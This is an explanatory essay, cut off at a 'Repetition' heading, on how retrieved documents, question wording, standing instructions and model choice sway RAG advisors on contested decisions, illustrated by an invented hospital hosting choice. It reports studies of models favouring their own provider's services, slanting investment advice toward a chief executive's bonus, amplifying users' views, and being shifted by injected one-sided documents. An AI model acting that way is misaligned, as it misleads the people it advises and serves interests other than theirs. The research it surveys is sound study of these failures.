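# How retrieved documents sway AI advisors on contested institutional decisions

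## Retrieval-augmented advisors and decisions with no agreed answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents and a language model reads them before answering. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge missing from its training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. This is useful to institutions such as banks, ministries and hospitals, which hold thousands of documents that no public model has seen.

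An advisor is a RAG system that people in an institution consult before making a decision they remain responsible for. Some of their questions have a plain answer, such as when a contract expires, but others do not. A contested decision is one on which informed people disagree and for which no record or later event gives the correct answer.

In an invented example, a hospital group's board will vote next week on where to run its patient records, booking and imaging systems. The group can host everything with one cloud supplier (option A), split the systems between two suppliers (option B), or run them in its own data centre (option C). The chief information officer types the question into the group's advisor and, a few seconds later, reads a page that recommends B, with five citations.

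### From the question to the answer

Someone decides what the advisor can find long before anyone asks it about hosting. The hospital's document store might hold contracts, outage logs, board minutes, regulators' guidance, trade articles and suppliers' white papers. Software splits these documents into passages short enough to search. The crudest method cuts at a fixed length, often in the middle of a thought, so a passage on how a second supplier halved another hospital's downtime can end just before the sentence about the extra engineers this required.

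Before searching, many systems rewrite the user's question, break it into parts or add related terms, because people's questions are short and rarely resemble the text that answers them. One method, HyDE, has a model write a hypothetical answer and then searches for passages that resemble it. This is sensible for a factual question. For the hosting question, the hypothetical answer may well favour one option, and the search could then return passages that favour the same one. Tang and colleagues warn that the search step will find matches for generated text whether or not the stored documents support it, and that a weaker answer is the only sign of a bad rewrite.

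The search can match exact words or compare numerical representations of meaning, and many systems do both and merge the two rankings. A second model may then reorder the candidates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a further step, context assembly, which removes duplicates, checks that the passages cover different aspects of the question and favors recent or specialist sources. The remaining documents, called the retrieved set, are given to the model for that one question.

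Ranking of this kind favours relevant passages. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that relevance does not constrain the mix of positions, so every passage can be highly relevant while the set covers only one side. Suppose that consultants who sell two-supplier migrations have published more on hospital hosting than anyone else. Four of the five passages may then favour B. This is a one-sided selection, a retrieved set of documents that are each acceptable on their own but mostly favour one option.

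The model receives the question, the retrieved documents and standing instructions that the person reading the answer usually never sees. The template Yang and colleagues used in their experiments is a typical example. It tells the model to answer directly in three to five sentences, use only the retrieved documents, ground each substantive claim in them, and not refuse or ask for more merely because the evidence is limited. These rules could work for a help desk, but on the hosting question they come close to forbidding the model from replying that five passages are too few to base a choice on.

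In newer systems the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Such an agent can run a second search for the case for C, which a system with a fixed sequence of steps would not do. But in the systems Tang and colleagues examined, the agent did not control which documents were available to retrieve. If nobody at the hospital ever filed a good account of in-house hosting, more searching will not find one.

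Uncertainty can arise at any of these points. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a 2025 seminar of search and language researchers, traces it to vague user requests, each component of the system and a changing world. The report adds that current systems seldom show users any of this uncertainty. The chief information officer therefore sees only a recommendation and five citations.

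### Why accuracy cannot grade the advice

Parts of the answer can be factually wrong. If it misstates the notice period in the current contract, someone can open the contract and check. The recommendation can't be checked this way, and a standard method from public administration helps to show why.

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written with the UK public sector in mind, divides the work between two groups of people. Subject experts establish how each option performs, from objective evidence as far as possible. The decision stakeholders, meaning the people whose preferences count, supply the preferences, which the guide describes as "necessarily subjective". The overall value of an option is then

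V = (v₁ × w₁) + (v₂ × w₂) + (v₃ × w₃) + …

Each v is the value stakeholders give to the option's performance on one criterion, usually from 0 to 100. Each w is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. A weight should reflect how much the stakeholders care about the difference between the worst and best levels on that criterion. The criterion's name is a poor guide to its weight, since "safety" sounds important even when the options barely differ on it.

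Now suppose that everyone at the hospital agrees on the facts, and even on these invented scores:

| Option | Resilience | Control over data | Ease of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one supplier | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| B: two suppliers | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| C: in-house | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An operations director who weights the columns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 50 for A, 71 for B and 20 for C, and so prefers B. A data-protection lead with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 gets 28, 48 and 60, and prefers C. The head of IT, who cannot recruit engineers, uses 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, gets 78, 58 and 10, and prefers A. None of them has a fact wrong, so marking B as correct in an answer key would mean treating the operations director's priorities as correct.

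Cost is another source of disagreement. The guide leaves it out of the weighted sum and has people compare it with the overall benefit afterwards, so the board would still have to decide how much money the extra resilience is worth.

The board can use facts to rule out some options. If one option is worse than another on every criterion, including cost, the board can drop it however anyone weighs those criteria. But the facts can't determine which of the remaining options to choose, and later events won't settle the question either. If the group chooses B and has five years without trouble, nobody will have seen how those years would have gone under A. If it chooses A and the supplier fails in the second year, the choice may still have been reasonable given what the board knew at the time.

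Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, made the stronger claim that public policies responding to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". A hosting contract is a smaller problem than the ones they had in mind, and much more of it can be checked, but the disagreement over weights is similar. The same disagreement occurs in purely technical choices. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six models 220 contested questions, including whether a small team should build on REST or GraphQL, two styles of interface between programs. They argue that when no answer is correct, what matters is whose judgment the user is receiving.

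Most tests of RAG systems don't address that point. Tang and colleagues observe that researchers evaluate agent-driven RAG systems almost exclusively on six public question sets, in which a sentence or two of text contains the evidence for each answer. A high score on these sets is good evidence that a system can find facts, but we can infer very little from it about how the system will handle the hosting question.

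### Stance and stance stability

People can grade an answer's stance, meaning the option it favours or its neutrality. An answer can mention an option without favouring it, and a page that describes A, B and C at equal length may still favour B in its last line.

For questions with two sides, Yang and colleagues score each answer as +1 (in favour), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against), then average these values over many questions to get a stance score. They leave out refusals, blocked answers and unreadable ones, because counting those as zeros would make a system look more neutral than it is. Because the stance score is an average, a score near 0 can come from strong answers in both directions. The hosting question has three options that do not fall along a single scale, so it is simpler to record each answer as A, B, C or none.

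A response's stance is easier to agree on than its merit. Pradhan and colleagues had two language models score each response from −4 to +4 according to which side it backed and how strongly, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.98. This agreement suggests that stance is a usable measure, though it doesn't prove that a hospital board would read the responses the same way.

Stance stability is the degree to which an advisor's stance stays the same under changes that should not affect it. If the hospital's staff reword the question and shuffle the five passages, and the advisor answers B every time, its stance is stable under those two changes.

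Repeatability means getting the same answer each time the same prompt is sent, and it is not guaranteed even when temperature, the setting for random variation in word choice, is zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), researchers sent identical prompts to two older models at that setting. GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. With slightly altered prompts, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. *Dating the Model* (2026) attributes such variation to conditions that users of an online model cannot control, such as how many requests the provider processes together, the numerical precision and the type of chip. These percentages count differences in text, and two differently worded outputs can both recommend option B. An advisor might also be perfectly repeatable but unstable, returning B on every run of one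 prompt and A on every run of the same prompt with the passages in reverse order.

Experiments on questions with reference answers show that consistency is also separate from accuracy. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that between 15% and 30% of questions drew more than one answer from a model when paraphrased. Some models were highly consistent, but often with low accuracy. Inconsistency is an equally poor guide to error. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, added a check that withheld a decision if equivalent wordings led to different results. On the final test data, the check withheld 11 decisions, 10 of which had agreed with the reference judgment. It did better on the earlier validation data, where 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had disagreed. The references were themselves provisional and made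 with AI assistance, so the exact split deserves little weight. Inconsistency still shows that something irrelevant can change the result, but it doesn't show which result was right.

Faithfulness is probably the most misleading of these properties because it looks like a safeguard. A faithful answer is consistent with the retrieved documents, but Yang and colleagues note that it can restate a one-sided context and still do well on the usual faithfulness measures. The hospital's page could pass every such check, since all five citations are real and each sentence matches its source, yet the board would never learn that the case for C was missing. Citations also do not establish that the documents produced the recommendation. Tang and colleagues point out that a citation may merely supply a source for something the model would have written anyway. Checking whether the documents changed the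 recommendation requires the no-document baseline, which is what the model recommends when given only the question.

### What should move an advisor

Retrieving documents would be pointless if they never changed an advisor's recommendation. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, likewise describes updating on relevant evidence as intended behaviour. Problems arise when someone treats a skewed selection of documents as representative.

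New relevant facts and changed priorities are proper influences, and either should be able to change the recommendation. For example, the second supplier might announce that it will close its nearest data centre, which bears directly on the resilience of B. Or the board might decide that patient data must stay under the control of its own staff, which shifts the weights towards C.

Other influences are improper because they carry no information about the options or about what the hospital wants. Four articles that repeat the same argument for B provide only one argument. The order in which the model receives the passages and the size of a consultancy's publishing budget have no bearing on a data centre's reliability. Yet experiments have shown that changing only the mix of documents can shift the model's answer.

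This distinction is not always clear. Four hospitals that separately report outages under a single supplier are four pieces of evidence, whereas four articles about one outage are not, yet the passages may look much alike. The user's own opinion is also hard to classify. "We care most about control" states a priority, while "I am leaning towards A" gives the advisor nothing to reason from, although it may hint at unstated priorities. On public policy questions, Pradhan and colleagues found that three of their six models adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. The researchers do not say which behaviour is best. Amplifying the user's position is hard to defend in an advisor to a board, since the chief information officer would leave more confident without having considered anything new.

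This is also why stability alone does not make an advisor good. Usman gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small open-weight model, a choice between an office-based, a hybrid and a remote working policy, and varied the selection and order of the documents. The model chose hybrid in all 300 trials, and in all 50 trials with no documents as well. Hybrid may have been a sound answer each time, but the stability cannot show that, because a model that ignored the documents would have produced the same record. An advisor that answers "B" whatever the hospital's outage history, staffing or priorities is stable but useless. A good advisor keeps its recommendation when the passages are reordered but changes it when the board changes its mind about control, and an evaluator has to test for both.

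The hospital group faces these practical questions, in roughly this order. Should it ask an advisor about hosting at all, or only about some parts of the decision? If it does ask, how can the documents shift the recommendation towards B, and by how much? How could its staff measure that shift when there is no agreed right answer? Who could covertly add a document to the store, or publish more than everyone else, and what would reduce the effect? Should the advisor hedge, recommend an option, or set out all three with the conditions that favour each? What should the board read, alongside the recommendation, about how easily it might have been different? How much of the available guidance on these questions rests on solid evidence?

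## Choosing which procurement, risk and policy questions to give an advisor

The hospital's hosting question mixes facts and forecasts with the board's priorities, so the group could use its advisor for some parts of the decision and not for others. Institutions that already use language models for this kind of work differ widely in which parts they give the models.

### What institutions let these systems do

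Carolina Guide, an AI assistant for students at the University of South Carolina, is deliberately limited to questions about academic rules, such as whether one course can count towards two requirements. As Torkian and Zhou explain in *Carolina Guide* (2026), it searches only the policy documents that the university's departments have published. Each department owns its documents and can replace them without an engineer. The assistant does not recommend courses or speculate about whether a petition will succeed, and students take those questions to a human adviser.

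The software enforces these limits at several points. One component classifies each question before any search and refuses prohibited ones with a standard reply. If the search finds no passage similar enough to the question, the system refuses to answer and refers the student to a person. Another component checks the draft answer and can correct or reject it. Every substantive answer must include at least one citation. If a question only sounds out of scope, the system may offer the student a permitted version to click on.

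Torkian and Zhou tested the search on 90 questions about 16 documents. An experienced university adviser considered the top passage relevant for 98.9% of the questions. The system was also built to refuse unsafe questions, but it did this less reliably. On a separate set of 30 adversarial questions, it refused 86% of the unsafe ones and answered 93% of the harmless ones, though 30 questions are too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely.

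Georgia's state government has gone much further in procurement. NASCIO (2025), the association of US state chief information officers, published a description of a Georgia framework that extracts the main points from suppliers' proposals, scores them and matches justifications to the evaluation criteria. It is meant for procurement teams comparing several bids, especially for large technology projects. The description calls the resulting evaluations "objective, transparent, and defensible", but lists empirical validation among future enhancements. A team that receives bids with scores already attached may find it hard to judge them independently, no matter who formally makes the award.

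A more modest use in policy work is to sort documents that nobody has time to read. Researchers from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, piloted a way to classify more than 950 AI governance documents by categories such as the risks they cover and the industries they target. They first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Classifying policies is a very different task from recommending one.

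Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) report in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that many policymakers and analysts have begun using commercial models to interpret and even score AI legislation. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), US agencies might be tempted to use language models partly because they will have a lot to do and fewer people to do it.

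### Sorting the questions

What an advisor should be allowed to do with a question depends on what would settle it. The hospital's staff can work this out by asking four things in order:

1. Would two people agree on what counts as an answer? If not, the question is too vague, and they should rewrite it before going on.
2. Could someone settle it today by opening a document or checking a measurement?
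3. Will an event on or before a known date settle it?
4. Could two people agree on every fact and every forecast and still choose differently? If so, the question turns on priorities.

Some invented examples from the hospital:

| What would settle it | Procurement | Risk | Policy | What the advisor may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule or record | Does each bidder hold the security certificate we require? | Which systems failed their last recovery test? | Do our current rules let staff email records to patients? | Answer and cite the passage, or say that it found none |
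| A later event | Will this supplier finish the migration by 30 June? | Will any outage next year last more than four hours? | Will missed appointments fall by a tenth within six months if we send text reminders? | Give a probability for staff to log and score |
| Someone's priorities | Which of the qualified bids should win? | How much outage risk would we accept for more control over data? | Should doctors be free to choose their own AI tools? | Set out the facts and trade-offs, and apply weights that the board supplies |
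| Nothing yet, because it is too vague | Is this supplier any good? | Are we safe? | What should we do about AI? | Ask what the person means, or offer narrower questions |

Questions about rules and records suit an advisor best, because anyone who doubts the answer can check the cited page. The answer can still often be wrong. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) gave a small open-weight model 600 policy tasks and eleven short policies to search. One version of their system restricted the search to relevant policies and checked the citations. Every citation pointed to a passage the system had retrieved, but the system reached the reference decision only 53.8% of the time. A larger model would probably do better, but a person should still read the source before a hospital disqualifies a bidder over a missing certificate.

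The researchers also added a component that could overrule the model according to fixed rules. On tasks where policies conflicted, accuracy rose by 59.3 percentage points to 100%. On risk classification, it fell by 23.3 points. The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the reference answer to every conflict task was to send it for human review, so a rule that always does this will score 100%. It is still a sensible rule to copy. If the hospital's procurement policy and data-protection policy disagree, the advisor should quote both and pass the question to a person. Deciding how serious a risk is takes more judgment than a fixed rule can supply.

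Forecasts need a date and an event that people will recognise when it happens. "Will the migration be difficult?" has neither. "Will all imaging records be on the new system by 30 June?" has both, so the advisor can give a probability and staff can later score it. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an advisor who averages above 0.25 over many forecasts has added nothing. The hospital should also score its project managers on the same events, because it would otherwise use their forecasts.

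One controlled experiment gives some reason to expect models to do well where people can measure the outcome. IZA, a labour economics institute, describes how a model and human raters evaluated workers from the same noisy but objective performance signals. The model's ratings were substantially more accurate, and they did not change when a rating affected the worker's bonus. A hospital's outage logs are loosely similar evidence, but staff can only score forecasts about the option the board chooses.

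Once several bids meet the minimum requirements, choosing between them usually depends on priorities. The advisor can still collect what each bid offers on resilience, control and ease of running, and it can calculate the weighted scores once the board has set the weights. In the earlier example, it should report a score of 71 for B using the operations director's weights and 60 for C using the data-protection lead's. Asking only for "the best bid" is risky because the model then has to weigh the criteria somehow, and the board never sees the weights. Whether the advisor should also name an option is a separate decision, which official neutrality rules may affect.

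A vague question can be read as any of these. "Are we safe?" might mean whether the hospital passed its last security audit, how likely a serious attack is next year, or whether the board spends enough on prevention. An advisor that answers straight away picks one meaning without saying so. Carolina Guide's clickable alternatives are a good model, since they take the user a few seconds and show what the system can answer.

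### Advice that varies when the documents do not

Experimental evidence supports separating the screening of bids from the choice of a winner. McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo (2026) examined 123 proposals for 31 IT services projects that the State of Ohio ran in 2023 and 2024. According to Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*, they had three reasoning models (OpenAI o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1) score the proposals repeatedly, and compared the results with the scores of experienced procurement staff. On compliance, such as whether a bidder held the required certificates, the models' scores were relatively stable and agreed fairly well with the human ones. On the qualities that set bidders apart, such as past experience, implementation approach or claims of innovation, the same proposal could get meaningfully different scores from one run to the next, even though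 the prompt was unchanged. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (2026) also reports material volatility in models' scores in controlled demonstrations.

Supply Chain Now suggests treating volatile scores as a sign that a proposal needs closer human review. Stable scores don't show that a proposal needs less review, since a model that always leans the same way can also produce them, as in Usman's trials.

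Different models also read the same text differently. Carvão and colleagues gave six commercial models the same AI policies, prompt and scoring guide. The guide covered five aims, and the models scored how strongly each policy addressed them, from 0 to 100. These are some of the scores for the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms:

| Model | Antitrust | Civil and human rights | Safety and security |
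|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.75 | 29 | 28.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 33.33 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 53.75 | 25 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 60.25 | 13.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 77.5 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.75 | 45 | 11.25 |

All six models correctly classified a competition law, but an official who asked how far it also concerns civil rights could have got a score of 29 or 60, depending on which product the office had bought.

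The researchers compared these scores with those from their own system, which measures how close in meaning a policy's passages are to each item in the guide. Its scores for the five aims ranged only from 39 to 50, and the researchers argue that commercial models flatten policies by concentrating on the headline theme. That is not obvious, because a competition law may simply deserve a high score for competition. Their system detects whether a topic is present but doesn't distinguish provisions that promote something from those that restrict it, and they acknowledge that its method can squeeze scores towards the middle. The disagreement among the six commercial models is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on that system.

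Broader questions produced less disagreement. When GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 sorted 883 documents by main aim, they put broadly similar numbers into antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, and differed mostly over what belonged under national security and what under safety. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a similar pattern with a US rule on access to advanced AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all identified the rule as a national security document. Given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also picked out its cybersecurity safeguards and audit mechanisms, while Grok still treated it primarily as an export control document. The researchers did not test different prompts systematically, so another wording might narrow or widen these gaps.

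A buyer may also worry that a model might favour the company that made it. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) compared benchmark results with how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked their own and their competitors' products for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, or one extra place in every five rankings, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency. The effect is small, and benchmarks are an imperfect measure of a product's worth to a particular buyer.

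Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, found much larger effects in a setting closer to the hospital's. They gave 13 models programming tasks in 20 scenarios, each requiring an outside service such as file storage or a database. Several cloud companies offered comparable services for each scenario. Ten of the models had ties to one of those companies, and three had no known ties to any of them. The researchers calculated each tied model's bias as

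bias = (how often it chose its own company's services) − (how often the three untied models chose them)

The subtraction accounts for services that may be popular with every model. When the models wrote code in a single step, six of the ten showed a statistically significant positive bias. The largest was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When that model worked as an agent and built a ten-file project over many steps, its bias was 39.2 points. Early choices also tended to persist. In projects where Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service for the first file, Google's average share in four later files was 90.3%, even though the tasks for those files did not depend on the first.

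In one version of the test, the prompt listed the documented alternatives, but this did not consistently reduce the bias. A balanced set of documents may therefore not be enough to produce balanced advice. The models were choosing a service while writing code, which is a different task from advising a board, and the experiment did not establish what caused their choices. Still, if a bidder for the hosting contract also makes the advisor's model, the hospital should at least put the same question to a model from a company that isn't bidding.

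Consulting a second model helps less if both lean the same way. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) studied advice on seven common business tensions, such as whether a firm should use technology to automate its workers' jobs or to augment them. Fortune (2026) reports that they ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and asked each model to pick one of two options. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly preferred augmentation to automation, the long term to the short term, and distinctive products to commodities. Better prompts and richer context had limited effect.

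Long-term thinking may be good advice for most firms, so a consistent preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. But advice that hardly depends on the client's circumstances is of little use to a firm with a short-term problem, such as running out of cash in March. Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to prevailing internet discourse and management buzzwords. If they are right, three models that all recommend splitting the hospital's systems between two suppliers may reflect the same fashionable opinion, and the board should not treat their answers as three independent recommendations.

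The standing instructions can change the advice too. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models how much a fictional company should invest in projects such as a research programme. They kept the evidence about each project the same but varied two sentences in the instructions, which told the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. They also changed the request to ask for a recommendation to that reader. The company's projected operating income was either just above or just below the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus, and cutting the investment would raise that income.

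When the company was going to miss the target, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor. Some reaction to a shortfall is reasonable, so the researchers treat the 3.8-point difference as the effect of the reporting line. The evidence for that difference is borderline (p = 0.065). Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor combined gives a difference of 4.2 points, with stronger evidence (p = 0.027). Three of the eight models showed no significant increase under the chief executive. A follow-up found a larger gap among four models that all reported to the chief executive. Their recommended cut grew by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's own and by 4.2 points when it was another executive's.

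An institution could write "You advise the chief information officer" into the standing instructions without much thought. The study by So and Imas did not test whether such a sentence would tilt advice towards a supplier the officer prefers, but its results are a good reason to know the sentence is there.

### Fixing the model and the options first

Any of these influences could be mistaken for an effect of the documents. Suppose the hospital adds ten reports on in-house hosting to its store, and in the same week the provider updates the advisor's model. The advisor recommended B in 16 of 20 runs before both changes, and in only 8 of 20 afterwards. If staff then run the updated model with the old documents and it recommends B in 9 of 20 runs, most of the fall came from the update.

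The hospital therefore has to hold the model and its instructions constant to learn much about the effect of its documents. It should choose one model version and, where the provider allows, use it throughout a comparison. Carvão and colleagues advise government agencies to document which model and version they used, how they prompted it and what validation they performed. This is easy to neglect. Torkian and Zhou describe Carolina Guide as writing its answers with GPT-4 Turbo, but they ran their experiments with GPT-4o-mini, so the refusal rates they measured may not hold for the system they describe.

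Staff should describe options A, B and C in the same format and at about the same length, and keep a copy of the wording. The hospital could also remove suppliers' names before it passes bids to the advisor, since the name is the most obvious cue for a model that favours its maker. The US Department of Commerce (2026) has a method called Fair Evaluation and Anonymous Review, which replaces contractors' names with anonymous identifiers and removes logos so that evaluators concentrate on the substance of each bid. Other cues would remain, because a product description often identifies the company. Hiding the name also hides the supplier's track record, which is relevant evidence, so staff would have to supply that separately.

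When staff cannot hide a detail from the advisor, they can swap it and check whether the answer changes. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) tested 22 models on pairs of CVs, one with a male first name and one with a female first name, and presented every pair twice with the names exchanged. If a model's choice moves with the name, the model is responding to the name. The hospital can do the same with the order of its options. Three options can appear in six orders, so five runs of each give 30 answers. The order hardly matters if B wins 28 of them, but if B wins only when it comes first, the advisor is responding to the order and has not really recommended B.

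Staff can keep the model, instructions and options the same, vary only the documents, and see whether the advice changes more than it does between identical runs.

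## How retrieved documents move an advisor's position

A document can influence the hospital's advisor only if the search finds it, and the search results depend on what the user types. The chief information officer might ask "Where should we host our systems?" or "Why are so many hospitals splitting their systems between two suppliers?" The second question contains a claim, and the search will look for passages that resemble it.

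### The wording of the question

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a large collection of disputed yes-or-no questions. To find pages on both sides, Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements, such as "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism", and searched Google for both. Searching for one statement also turned up pages that argued against it, so the wording of a search does not fully determine which side it finds. Searching for both is still a sensible precaution, which an advisor skips when it runs a single search on the user's own words.

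The wording of a question also affects how a model uses the retrieved documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compared three phrasings of health questions. Models answered correctly most often when the question leaned towards the right answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned towards the wrong one. *FramingQA* (2026) tested for the same weakness in law, medicine and finance, using nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). A model could score well on each phrasing separately and still change its answer between phrasings based on the same facts.

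In a long conversation the wording keeps changing, and each new question can start a new search. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, built a benchmark of such conversations. GPT-4o wrote 15 questions on each of 1,180 contested topics in 12 fields, including data privacy and nutrition. Between 30% and 40% of the questions were meant to ask for counter-evidence, criticise the methods behind a claim, pose a hypothetical or ask about trade-offs. For every question, the model under test wrote a search query, received the top 20 web pages along with the conversation so far, and answered. GPT-4o then labelled the answer supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

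The label could change up to 14 times in a conversation. With temperature at zero, it changed 1.9 times on average for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 5.4 times for Llama-4-Maverick and 9.2 times for GPT-4o-mini. Higher temperatures made almost no difference, so random word choice does not explain the changes. Newer models have since replaced all three.

These counts are hard to interpret because the paper describes GPT-4o's labels as stances on the main topic, while the instructions to GPT-4o define "supportive" as agreeing with the premise of the question. Suppose someone asks the hospital's advisor how two suppliers would improve resilience, and then why one supplier might be more reliable. An advisor that favours two suppliers throughout would support the first premise and dispute the second, which counts as a change. An advisor that agreed with both would count as stable, although it had reversed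 its position. Ratnakar and Raghavendra reviewed 500 of the labels and agreed with them, but their agreement doesn't make the counts easier to interpret if the problem is the definition itself.

The benchmark combines three quantities into a "chameleon score":

C = √((S² + K² + R²) / 3)

S is the share of turns on which the label changed. K is the average confidence at those turns. R, the source re-use rate, is the average share of an answer's sources that had already appeared in the conversation. All three run from 0 to 1, and a higher score is supposed to be worse. K comes from words such as "clearly" or "likely" in GPT-4o's explanation of its label, so it may reflect GPT-4o's certainty more than the tested model's.

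The reported scores are about 0.39 for Gemini, 0.44 for Llama and 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini. They don't seem to follow from the formula, which gives about 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini's reported averages and would still give 0.60 if the model's confidence were zero.

Ratnakar and Raghavendra argue that models that keep citing the same sources defer more to the question's wording. They report a correlation of 0.429 between source re-use and stance changes, and one of 0.627 between re-use and confidence. They also plot the score against re-use, but the score includes re-use, so the two would tend to rise together anyway. The problem with the correlations is that they pool three very different models. GPT-4o-mini had the most re-use, the most changes and the highest confidence, and Gemini was lowest on all three. Pooling them would produce positive correlations even if re-use made no difference within any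 single model. Re-use is also not necessarily a fault, since an advisor with only six relevant documents has to re-use them.

### The mix of views

The mix of views in the document store also affects an advisor's answers. Yang and colleagues added true but one-sided documents to a collection covering 210 contested questions. When the additions made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models they tested moved towards the favoured side. They added documents at four levels, and the shift grew at each one. The researchers told the models to use only the retrieved documents, which probably made the shift larger. They were simulating an attacker, but an unintentionally one-sided selection could have a similar effect.

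In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave models arguments directly instead of having them search. They took 107 contested issues, with human-written arguments for each side, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They worded the questions neutrally and randomized the order of the arguments. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4 and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on every issue. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini only on the ten issues where the first five models disagreed most. All of these are older models now, though several were leading ones at the time.

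Stances generally moved in the direction of the arguments, and moved further when the arguments were all on one side. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. The effect was weaker with three arguments on one side and one on the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured removal in 93.3% of answers when most of the arguments were for it, and opposed removal in 59.4% when most were against.

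A single dissenting argument sometimes had a very large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it judged the law unfavourably every time. Adding one argument in favour cut this to 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument shifted answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. The hospital's recommendation could therefore depend on whether the advisor retrieves one good account of in-house hosting.

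Arguments sometimes moved a model away from the side they supported. For example, one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2 percentage points more favourable to the ban. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when it had no arguments, but stopped refusing once it had some, even if they were balanced. A model that declines to take sides when an institution tests it without documents may therefore take sides once search is switched on.

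Academic language can carry a point of view too. Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, collected 1,117 articles on COVID-19 treatments, some promoting treatments that health regulators had not approved. They used statistical patterns of word pairs to identify several kinds of discourse, such as support for disputed drugs. They then compared the answers that four small or old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B) wrote with and without retrieved passages of each kind.

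With the ordinary prompt, answers about disputed treatments became closer in meaning to texts supporting those treatments. Their average similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.87, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. For texts about research ethics, it stayed at 0.78. Similarity is a weak measure of stance, because an answer that describes a passage in order to reject it will also resemble the passage. The prompt also told the models to use only the retrieved text. It is unclear whether the effect on meaning was statistically significant with the ordinary prompt, since the paper's discussion reports significance only for a more elaborate prompt, while its table marks the effect as significant for both.

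That more elaborate prompt described a discourse and told the model to reflect it. Without any retrieved passages, Gemini 2.0 Flash first rejected hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin as a treatment, then called it potentially effective under this prompt. The reversal is fairly dramatic, but it shows the effect of the prompt's instruction more than the influence of documents.

Whatever the mix of views, a model has to condense many retrieved facts into a few. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) points out that the model's choice of facts determines whose framing survives. If the hospital's advisor reads five passages and writes three sentences, it has to give some passages more weight than others.

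### Repetition

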